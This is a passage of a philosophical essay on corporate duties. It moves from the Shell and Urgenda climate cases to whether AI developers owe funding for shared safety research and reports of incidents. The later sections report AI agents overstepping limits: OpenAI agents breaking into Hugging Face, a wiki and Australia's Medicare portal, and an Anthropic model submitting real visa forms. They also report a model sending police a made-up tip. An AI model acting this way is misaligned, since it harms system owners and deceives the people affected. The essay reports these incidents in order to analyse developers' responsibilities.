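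The appeal court reached that obligation in four steps:

1. Protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, as Urgenda, KlimaSeniorinnen and decisions from countries including Pakistan, Colombia and India confirm.
2. Human rights generally bind governments, not companies. But the values behind them are so important that judges may use them to interpret open-ended rules of private law.
3. Dutch private law contains such a rule. Under Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, it is unlawful to breach unwritten standards of proper social conduct.
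4. International guidelines on business and human rights help to show what those standards require of a company like Shell.

Lawyers call the second step indirect horizontal effect. The claimants sued Shell under the duty of care that everyone in the Netherlands has, not directly under the right to life. The court then used human rights to decide what that duty requires of an oil company. According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), the court concluded that all companies must do their part, especially those whose products have contributed to climate change.

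The best-known guidelines in the fourth step are the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Principle 11 calls on companies to avoid infringing people's human rights and to address harmful effects "with which they are involved". They should investigate the harm their activities may cause and prevent or reduce it, in proportion to their size. Under the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), companies should also help to remedy harm they have caused or contributed to. Neither document is legally binding, but Shell had endorsed both, and the court treated them as evidence of what society expects.

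These standards assign companies a narrower role than governments. A state must protect people even from dangers it did nothing to create, whereas Principle 11 applies to a company only if it has some involvement in the harm. The principle supports a duty to investigate one's own risks much better than a general duty to pay for whatever research the public needs. For example, an oil company clearly has the required involvement in climate change, but an equally rich bakery would have far less, and its wealth would not make up the difference under Principle 11.

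### Why the court refused to set a percentage

Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains that the court could order Shell to cut emissions by a specific amount only if Shell had an obligation to cut them by that amount and was in danger of breaching it. The judges considered Shell's own emissions separately from those of its customers. Companies conventionally call emissions from their own installations scope 1, emissions from the energy they buy scope 2, and the rest, including those from customers burning their fuel, scope 3.

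The court saw no threatened breach on scope 1 and 2 emissions because Shell already had targets in line with what Milieudefensie demanded. On scope 3 emissions, TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* quotes the court as finding too little scientific consensus on a reduction percentage for an individual company.

The percentages in the evidence were for the whole world or for particular fuels. The IPCC found in 2022 that pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C involved a 48 per cent cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2030, with a range of 36 to 69 per cent across the models. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2021 that emissions from oil would have to fall by around 35 per cent and those from gas by 18 per cent. Its 2023 figures were 28 per cent for oil and 23 per cent for gas.

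Even an agreed figure for oil would not determine Shell's share, because dividing a collective duty also requires a premise about how much each party should do. The court also observed that a global average can be misleading when applied to one company. If Shell sells gas to a customer who would otherwise burn coal, Shell's scope 3 emissions rise even though global emissions fall.

The Urgenda court faced the same gap, since the range of 25 to 40 per cent applied to developed countries as a group. It relied on the climate treaties, in which each state had accepted responsibility for its own part. The Netherlands was also rich, had high emissions per person, and offered no good reason to do less than the group. Oil companies have no comparable treaty among themselves, so the appeal court would have had to choose a principle for dividing the reductions on its own authority.

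### Would the order have changed anything?

The court had another reason for refusing the scope 3 order. Shell sells fuel it buys from other producers as well as fuel it extracts. If it had to cut its customers' emissions, it could do so by reselling less of the fuel it buys, and other companies would take over the trade. Motorists would buy the same petrol from a different seller, and the people the order was meant to protect would be no safer.

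This looks inconsistent with Urgenda, where the State had argued that Dutch cuts would only leave room for other EU countries to emit more. The courts there refused to assume that other countries would respond in this way. But a country that burns less coal has at least prevented the emissions from that coal, whatever others do later, while a company that hands a delivery contract to a competitor has not prevented any. This matters under Raz's requirement that the conduct make a significant difference to the right-holder's interest, because a duty that Shell could fulfil without protecting anybody is hard to justify by anybody's interest in protection.

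The argument is weaker against a demand that Shell extract less. Competitors can't take over oil that Shell leaves in the ground, although they may extract more of their own. Milieudefensie has started a second case to stop Shell from opening new oil and gas fields.

Courts may also disagree about customers' emissions. Sarliève (2026) reports in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* that in June 2026 a Paris court required the oil company TotalEnergies to account for emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, Milieudefensie says the French judges rejected TotalEnergies's claims that it had no influence on these emissions and that an obligation would be ineffective. However, Milieudefensie has an interest in the precedent, and requiring a company to account for emissions is less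 demanding than requiring it to cut them by 45 per cent.

### The case before the Dutch Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026 and has not yet ruled. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) predicts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, after an opinion from the court's Advocate General. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the court will review whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and adequately explained their reasoning. Shell agrees that climate change requires urgent action but says the appeal court decided correctly.

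Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argues that the appeal court applied different standards to two parts of the same question. In Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Hoogste rechter buigt zich over historische Klimaatzaak van Milieudefensie tegen Shell*, he says the court considered a wide range of sources when deciding whether Shell had a duty, but looked only for scientific consensus when deciding what the duty required. He thinks courts should apply the same test to both.

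Cox has a point, because judges often decide how careful someone should have been without scientific consensus, and science could not settle a fair division among companies anyway. But an order that restricts a large energy supplier for years affects many people who are not in court, which is a reason to demand firmer support for a specific number than for the existence of a duty.

He also argues, in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, that the court should have treated the differing scientific figures as a reasonable range and chosen a percentage for Shell from within it, much as the Urgenda court did. But the figures are for the world or a whole sector, so even the lowest is not a minimum for Shell until someone justifies applying it equally to every company.

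An order modelled on KlimaSeniorinnen would avoid this difficulty. A court could require Shell to set a target for its customers' emissions and publish its reasons, but let Shell choose the number. Milieudefensie did not ask the appeal court for such an order, only for cuts of specific percentages.

### No general right to protection in the United States

Judges elsewhere have refused to derive even a much smaller duty from a constitutional right. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the United States Supreme Court considered the case of Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old in Wisconsin whose father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse. They had briefly taken Joshua into custody, then returned him to his father. They later recorded more suspicious injuries but did not remove him again.

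Joshua and his mother claimed that the county had deprived him of liberty without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids. The court rejected the claim six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the clause limits what the state may do to people and does not guarantee them a minimum level of safety. The state has a constitutional duty to protect someone it holds in custody, because it has taken away that person's ability to look after himself. Joshua was in his father's care when he was injured, and the majority thought the state had neither created the danger nor made him more vulnerable to it. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that Wisconsin had set up a system that led everyone else to leave suspected abuse to the social workers, so its failure to act was not mere inaction.

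The majority's rule resembles the libertarian position on risk, in which positive duties arise only from what an agent has already done to someone. Under that rule, a city that never built a flood wall would not violate its residents' constitutional rights, however cheap the wall was. The ruling left Wisconsin free to create a duty to protect children through its own legislation or negligence law.

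### From legal duties to moral ones

Joshua's moral claim was far stronger than any individual's claim in the climate cases. He was in grave danger, the social workers knew about it, and removing him from the house would have taken little effort. His interest easily passes the sufficiency test. Yet he lost, while Urgenda, acting on behalf of people whose individual risks were much harder to establish, won an order that affected an entire economy.

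Much of this difference comes from the legal texts. European judges were applying a convention under which they had long recognised duties to protect life, whereas the American majority was interpreting a clause about what a state may not do. Neither result shows whether one person's interest can morally justify a duty on others. A court can enforce a right that a treaty created for some other reason, or refuse to enforce a moral right that the constitution does not include.

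The size of a legal duty can also depend on facts that have little moral weight. The Dutch government's earlier target of 30 per cent helped Urgenda prove that 25 per cent was a minimum. A government that had never announced a target might have been harder to sue, but its residents would have been in just as much danger.

Judges also have reasons for restraint that do not apply to the parties they judge. They have no mandate to divide a burden among companies that are not in court, and they should not issue orders they cannot justify from the evidence before them. So the court's refusal to set a percentage for Shell does not imply that every percentage is morally acceptable. Shell's managers have to decide how much oil and gas to extract and sell next year whether or not scientists agree on a figure. If the company has a duty to do its part, they need to choose a share of the burden that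 they can defend to the people at risk.

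## Do AI developers owe money for shared safety research and evaluation?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Like Shell's managers, their executives have to decide how much to contribute to solving a common problem before anyone has settled each company's share. They could contribute money or computing power to safety research or to evaluation, which means testing what a system can do and how it behaves. Much of this work benefits only the company that does it, so we first need to identify which parts are shared.

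### Which safety goods are shared?

Suppose a developer finds a way to detect when a model is concealing its plans. No other company can use the method while it is secret. Once the developer publishes it, every other company can use it without leaving less for anyone else, and the developer can't charge them. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, counts on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes a strategy in which other companies adopt safety techniques after one company publishes them.

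| Good | Can the provider exclude others? | Does one user leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety method | No | No |
| Open test suite | No | Sometimes, if developers train models on its questions |
| Testing body's services | Yes | Yes, because testers have limited time |
| In-house results | Yes, until release | No |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No |

Published methods and open test suites are public goods, although a test suite can become less useful with repeated use. Developers are the main users of this research. The lower risk it produces is also a public good, but it benefits everyone, including people who never use an AI system. A developer might owe its competitors money for research it uses, or owe the public money for protection. These would be separate debts with different grounds.

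An evaluation of one company's model is mainly about that model, but others can learn from it if the results are published. In November 2026 the French presidency announced that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and three other companies had signed a text supporting independent assessments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The directory would be a public good, but the announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

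### Why developers may spend too little

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers undersupply safety research because much of the cost is fixed and upfront, while many of the benefits spill over to others. A race for market share also distorts what they spend on research. And if one company had an accident comparable to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the whole industry's reputation would suffer, so a company that prevents such an accident also protects its competitors. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends insurance as part of the solution, but the point about spillovers doesn't depend on that recommendation.

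Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Any developer that pays for it alone loses $6 million. A joint fund would solve this problem, because the method is worth $20 million to the five together, $10 million more than it costs.

Now suppose the method costs $30 million and also gives the public $50 million worth of protection. The five developers would lose $10 million even if they cooperated perfectly, although the total benefit of $70 million is more than twice the cost. An industry fund that served only its members' interests would not pay for this method.

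*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a shortage of computing power, or compute, rather than a shortage of money. In Gan's model, a single lab initially devotes 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, 5 per cent to safety research, and 45 per cent to serving customers. With this split, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, while limiting what customers give up and how long progress is delayed.

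Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research finishes. In the baseline case, taking compute from capability research involves a smaller loss if customers would end up with less than 63.5 per cent of the compute after that research finishes. Otherwise, taking it from customers involves the smaller loss.

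Gan also applies the model to one lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, customers lose less when the compute comes from capability research, even if they could use everything the lab later releases. But some of the 73 per cent may pay for safety research or internal use, so the share spent on capability research could be lower.

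In the baseline, customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a lower starting risk. Gan warns that these results come from a scenario built on judgments about risk and are not estimates of real probabilities. If the scenario is even roughly right, 5 per cent is far too little. The model has only one lab, so it leaves out the temptation to wait for a competitor's research. That temptation would make the real shortage worse.

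### What developers pay now

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Another £12 million in February 2026 brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund, along with governments and charities. The fund has awarded money to over 60 projects and offers up to £1 million to each.

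The industry has an older fund of its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports that the association's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and philanthropic donors have provided more than $10 million since October 2023. The fund supports independent safety research and standardised third-party evaluations. It has made two rounds of grants, and the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

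These sums are tiny beside the companies' revenues. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's $7.5 million grant, the two funds total about $46 million. Anthropic has supported both. Its revenue from January to September 2026 was $33.242 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), which reports figures from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even if Anthropic had paid for both funds alone, its contribution would equal about 0.14 per cent of those nine months' revenue, and its actual share was smaller.

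Despite this revenue, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, mostly because of accounting adjustments. It still had $131 billion in cash, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 0.14 per cent leaves out the company's own safety research, some of which it publishes, so it is a poor measure of how much Anthropic spends on safety. But it does show that Anthropic could afford to give much more to shared funds.

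Developers also contribute by giving outside evaluators access. Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic would give "employee-like access" to a permanent team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR. The evaluators had begun work by November. He wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Providing access takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but somebody still has to pay the evaluators.

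Six companies have signed a voluntary agreement with the US government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December 2026 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. An auditor who checks one company's models serves that company, so hiring one does not yet contribute to a shared good. Amodei's proposed legislation would make independent testing and audits compulsory and, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would also let the government block models it judged unsafe.

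Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and have now modelled the body on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It had not launched when The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* in September 2026, but the companies hoped to start it by the end of that year or early in 2027.

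The fullest description comes from a Chinese financial news site. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the body would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. The planners had not decided who could join or whether the body would test models itself. The article does not mention who would pay, but the body might charge its member firms, as FINRA does.

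### Autonomy and government funding

Raz thinks governments have a duty to ensure that everyone has an adequate range of options. If people lost control of very powerful AI systems, few would keep such a range. Governments therefore have a strong reason to fund research that makes losing control less likely. The research is only a means of protecting people's options, but the duty covers necessary means as well as social practices that are valuable in themselves.

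This argument applies to taxpayers in general, not to AI developers in particular. A government could fund the research from a bakery's taxes as well as from Anthropic's. The argument alone would require a developer to pay only the taxes the government sets.

An AI developer might also have a duty not to obstruct reasonable public schemes. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private AI regulator, but that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed it. Opposing one plan isn't wrong, since the plan may be bad. But a company that opposed every plan would help prevent the government from doing its duty, much like voters who refuse to fund options that other people need.

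The argument also does not cover every risk from AI. An AI system that helps criminals commit fraud can do serious harm and still leave its victims with enough worthwhile options, so research on preventing such fraud would need another justification.

### Security as an individual or joint right

People's interest in staying alive is a more direct ground. But a right based on one person's interest faces the same problem as with the sea wall. Suppose $1 billion of research would reduce everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million. For one person's interest alone to justify that cost, we would have to value her life at $1,000 trillion. But the research would prevent 8,000 deaths on average across eight billion people, at $125,000 each. Governments in rich countries often spend far more than that to prevent a death.

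The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk. But one person's interest would not be enough to ground the duty even if the research were extraordinarily effective. In Gan's more pessimistic scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points. If $1 billion achieved that, and a catastrophe would certainly kill this person, the cost would still be over $4 billion per expected life saved, counting only her life.

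People's combined interests can therefore support a collective right to the research, but an individual right to it is very hard to defend. Anyone alive could belong to the group that holds the collective right. As with the sea wall, the group can hold this right against governments and companies, but not against itself.

There is a good case that the duty to fund shared safety research and evaluation falls first on developers. Miller's connections pointed to different payers in the gravel company example, but with frontier AI, several of them point to the leading developers, which help create the risk, earn money from the systems that pose it, and can afford to pay. The developers also have the expertise to reduce the risk.

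Even so, a collective right to protection does not require developers to pay the full cost or determine how they should divide their share among themselves. As the appeal court found in the Shell case, a company may clearly have a duty to act even though nobody can derive a figure from that duty alone.

### Risk imposition and testing

An individual right more clearly requires developers to evaluate their own models. A company that exposes people to a serious risk must investigate that risk or stop. It cannot release a model and leave the testing to a public fund that may never do it.

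This ground can also require outside evaluators. Nozick thought people should check the relevant facts from the best feasible position before acting. A company's own staff may have a financial interest in the model's release, or may have stopped noticing a weakness in their procedures. If independent evaluators would probably find serious problems that the staff miss, relying on the staff alone does not meet Nozick's standard. The company would then have to pay for outsiders, just as a chemical factory might have to hire a toxicologist. Anthropic's embedded evaluators fit this duty better than a grant to a university does.

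The duty is narrower for shared research. A developer that understands its own systems well has no duty on this ground to study a competitor's systems, or to publish what it learns for the competitor's benefit. If existing tests cannot show whether a model is safe, the developer must help invent better ones, wait for someone else to do so, or keep the model out of use. Paying into a fund to develop better tests is often the cheapest option, but the others are also permissible.

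A developer cannot adequately investigate some risks alone. For example, automated agents built by different companies may interact in ways that no company can test by examining only its own agents. The developers are then like the factories whose combined releases exceed the river's limit, and they need some joint testing if they want to continue.

Developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also cannot remove the risk by stopping, because copies stay in circulation. If such a release unjustifiably exposed people to danger, the developer owes research into countering that danger, just as the factories owe villagers a study of the chemicals already in their wells. This argument is weaker if the developer took proper care before a release that later proved dangerous.

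### Fairness among developers

Suppose ten developers fund alignment research, and an eleventh uses the published methods without paying. The eleventh owes the others a contribution, just as the fifth factory did when it relied on the other factories' study. This holds even on Simmons's demanding version of fairness, provided the eleventh developer's engineers knew the methods came from a joint scheme and thought them worth the price.

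A company cannot fairly bill its competitors for everything they copy. Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt Anthropic's published methods, because this makes the whole industry safer. A competitor that does so is accepting an invitation, so it owes Anthropic nothing under the principle of fairness. Likewise, the elves in Cullity's example had no claim to payment for repairs nobody requested. A debt is much more plausible when companies announce a joint fund, invite others to join and explain how they will share the costs.

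Meta is a harder case. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. The new standards body does not expect to assess Meta in its first round. If Meta never used the body's testing services, it would take nothing from the members by not paying. But if its engineers relied on test methods that the members had paid to develop, Zuckerberg's preference for independence would not excuse Meta from sharing the cost.

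A company could also refuse to pay because the scheme was unfair. 李 reports a worry in the industry that the standards body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might find it hard to help write the standards. Klosko's principle requires a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, so companies subject to rules designed to favour larger competitors have good reason to withhold their fees, at least until they have a say in the rules.

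Rawls's natural duty of justice can explain, within limits, why companies must start a research fund, though fairness cannot. The duty requires people to help create just institutions when the burden on them is small. A company with $33 billion in revenue can easily spare the staff and seed money. The duty would be much less clear if starting the fund required a fifth of the company's compute.

### Dividing a $500 million fund

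If developers agreed to share costs, they would still have to decide how to measure each one's share. In a hypothetical case, four developers pay into an annual fund of $500 million. One of them, Company D, gives its models away and has no revenue from them.

| Company | AI revenue | Share of training compute | Payment by revenue | Payment by training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 30% | $300 million | $150 million |
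| B | $30 billion | 30% | $150 million | $150 million |
| C | $10 billion | 30% | $50 million | $150 million |
| D | $0 | 10% | $0 | $50 million |

If they share the cost in proportion to revenue, each company pays 0.5 per cent of what it earns from AI. If they share it in proportion to training compute, A pays 0.25 per cent and C pays 1.5 per cent. C might reasonably call this a heavy burden on a company trying to catch up. A might answer that C's models are as powerful as its own and could do as much harm.

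Revenue roughly measures what a company gains from AI and can afford to pay. It suits an argument from capacity, and also one from fairness if companies with more customers gain more from safety research. But if payments were based on revenue, D would pay nothing, however dangerous its free models are. And when a conglomerate uses AI to improve its search engine or sell advertising, its AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest.

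Training compute is closer to a measure of risk, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. It is still crude, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same number of chips, and the charge would ignore what happens after release. Companies would also want an exemption for compute used in safety research, which would encourage them to relabel other work as safety research. Gan notes that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

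A mixed formula seems reasonable because the case for charging developers rests partly on risk and partly on their gains. If half the fund depended on revenue and half on compute, A would pay $225 million, B $150 million, C $100 million and D $25 million. The philosophical arguments don't require an exactly even split. A government could set the formula through a statutory levy. Gan reports that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, should fund safety research.

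Trout would instead set the charges through insurance. He wants a carefully designed mandate to encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover the major developers against catastrophic risks. Some insurers have funded safety research in other industries. Insurers can also charge riskier clients more, so premiums could reflect how careful a company is, unlike charges based on compute. But someone would have to price catastrophes that have never happened, and an error could leave a reckless developer paying too little.

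### Objections to making developers pay

Everyone benefits from safer AI, which is a persuasive reason for taxpayers to fund research that helps society withstand dangers from many sources. It is a less persuasive reason for them to fund research on risks that the developers themselves create. In the example of the $30 million method, the public's $50 million benefit is protection from the developers' own products. Similarly, a factory that would otherwise poison a village's drinking water could hardly call clean water a gift to the villagers and ask them to pay for it.

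Taxation has a practical advantage because governments can compel payment. A levy on developers would keep that advantage without charging the bakery. Developers still have their duties until there is a levy, but a later levy should give them credit for what they have already paid.

Companies may answer that they already do enough safety research of their own. Anthropic, for example, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to an announcement by Amodei that Common Dreams reproduces. Such work can satisfy a company's duty to investigate its own risks, but it helps other developers only if the company shares what it learns. Otherwise, several companies may solve the same problem separately.

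However, useful research that a company publishes should count as a contribution. A developer that spent $200 million on methods anyone could use would have done more for the shared good than one that paid $7.5 million. But companies choose what to publish and may prefer results that make them look good. An independent committee could decide how much credit each piece of research deserves, as long as the companies did not appoint all its members.

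A more worrying objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a company may use the gain to move faster. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share of compute for safety has little downside in the cases tested, as long as the safety work does not also advance capability. When it does, it becomes much more important to learn how large the effect is.

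The risk that safety research will also advance AI capabilities is a reason to choose projects carefully and change course when the evidence changes. Companies already have commercial reasons to pay for safety techniques that improve their products, so a shared fund can concentrate on work they would otherwise neglect, such as tests for dangerous behaviour. Some risk remains because even these tests can guide capability research, but capability research would continue if no one did safety research.

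Developers who pay their evaluators also create a conflict of interest, because evaluators who depend on one developer for their income may hesitate to publish bad news about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to trusting the industry to police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the commercial race he wants to slow.

Companies can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators or controlling what they publish. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that frontier companies pool their money in an assessment fund. Evaluators would then not depend on any single company, though they would still depend on the industry. The article proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by bringing together its founding members. If the Forum also chose the evaluators, they would depend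 on the industry even more.

The Alignment Project better separates its donors from the selection of projects. The UK AI Security Institute oversees that selection, and OpenAI has said that its money will not influence it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The AI Safety Fund has less distance from its donors because the Frontier Model Forum has managed it directly since the previous administrator announced in 2025 that it was closing. For embedded evaluators, freedom to publish matters as much as the source of their pay. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei's plan gives them this freedom, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. That freedom would be worthless if a company could use the exceptions to suppress any embarrassing finding.

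Finally, developers in other countries may refuse to contribute. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse in the Urgenda case because any country could use it to avoid doing its part. The excuse is partly valid for a large transfer of compute, since a company that gave up too much could lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Gan allows for this by letting policy delay any capability for at most 12 months. Amodei's plan leaves it to companies and governments to coordinate limits on the pace of AI progress.

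A company would hardly lose its lead by paying 0.5 per cent of its revenue. If a foreign competitor uses the resulting methods without paying, the companies that paid may have a complaint about fairness, but the people the competitor's models endanger are safer than if it had ignored the research.

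## Do AI developers owe others reports of their incidents?

A developer that pays into a research fund has less money for other things, but one that reports an incident keeps the information it shares and spends only some staff time sending it. Its main risk is that the report could lead to criticism, lawsuits, an investigation or lost customers.

This makes the sufficiency test much easier to pass. One resident had no right to the sea wall because it cost thousands of times more than it was worth to her, but a report can be worth more to one recipient than it costs. Suppose a report takes $50,000 of staff time, and a hospital that reads it avoids a one-in-ten chance of a $2 million break-in. The report is then worth $200,000 to that hospital alone.

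The exposure that comes with reporting is harder to weigh. A driver who dents a parked car can't treat the repair bill as a reason not to leave a note, and a company likewise can't treat the compensation it owes as a reason not to report an incident. But the company might also lose a trade secret, or lose customers over something harmless, and those burdens should be weighed.

A developer might have three duties, each with a different ground: to report incidents to people its system has already affected, to report them to people who face the same danger, and to add them to a common record that everyone can learn from.

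### Telling the people affected

If a company's AI agent enters someone's computer system without permission, the owner needs to know so that she can look for damage, close the gap and warn her customers. Often only the developer can tell her. Her interest alone justifies a duty to tell her, because doing so takes little effort and the developer's system created the need. She would have this right even if the agent had affected nobody else. The factories owed the villagers a study of their wells for a similar reason, but here the developer may already have investigated what happened.

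The owner has this right even if the agent did no damage. The developer may sincerely believe that the agent took nothing, but the developer has a stake in the answer, and the owner is entitled to check for herself.

OpenAI's record of reporting incidents in 2026 was uneven. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it immediately started working with Hugging Face and told the public the next day. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet.

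According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. OpenAI had historically treated misalignment as a research question and described it in technical publications. The lack of a standard is a fair excuse for not knowing which oddities in a training run to publish, but it would be a poor excuse for not telling a website's owner that agents had attacked the site.

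### Warning those in the same danger

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Although United had not endangered anyone on the TWA flight, any one passenger's interest in staying alive would have been enough to justify a duty to pass on the warning, and doing so would have required almost nothing of United. Of the positive duties considered so far, this is the easiest to ground in an individual right.

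The right has limits. As Raz observed, we often ought to give people useful information even though they have no right to it. A developer needn't tell a competitor about a faster way to run tests. But people do have a right to a warning when the danger is serious and they can do something about it.

If the developer's own agents cause the danger, the right not to be put at risk also supports the duty, because a company that keeps running them must at least warn the people they endanger. If an agent has only found a weakness in someone else's software, the developer is in United's position. The developer may not know who uses the software, but it can tell the software's maker or a national cyber security agency. But where thousands of unknown users each face a very small risk, one user's interest may not be enough to ground the duty, which would then have to rest on all their interests together.

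### Adding to a common record

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had a model practise filling in a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's live site and submitted that instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August, and processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

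The State Department had a claim to be told about the incident because the forms had arrived in its system. Other developers had no such claim, but they could still learn from it that a model may look for the real version of something when a practice version breaks.

That lesson is worth a little to many people. Suppose a report again costs $50,000, and each of 1,000 organisations that read it avoids a one-in-10,000 chance of a $2 million incident. The report is then worth $200 to each organisation and $200,000 in total. Only the readers' combined interests justify the cost, so the duty to contribute to a common record needs a collective right or a collective ground.

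Once a reporting scheme exists, fairness is a good candidate for grounding a duty to report. A developer that reads its competitors' reports while hiding its own incidents is free-riding. It mainly avoids harm to its reputation, since the company that reports most looks the most dangerous, even if it is only the most honest. A rule that binds every developer would reduce this disadvantage. The Romanian news article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they support compulsory reporting of agent incidents, and reducing this disadvantage may be one reason they do.

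Fairness does not require anyone to start a record of incidents, but Rawls's duty to help create just institutions might, since starting one is a small burden.

The reports companies publish now are a poor substitute. The security company Manifold collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the incidents had a full public account of the root cause, and only 12 per cent had the exact model and version disclosed. Participants in a US government workshop in May asked for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Without common formats, it is hard to tell whether two companies have had the same problem.

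### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes Medicare statistics on a website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened there from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

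On 10 September OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

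OpenAI couldn't report the breach until it noticed it, which took almost eight weeks. But a company that lets agents use the internet has to monitor them to respect other people's right not to be put at risk. Anthropic had the same problem. One of its models sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip that went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

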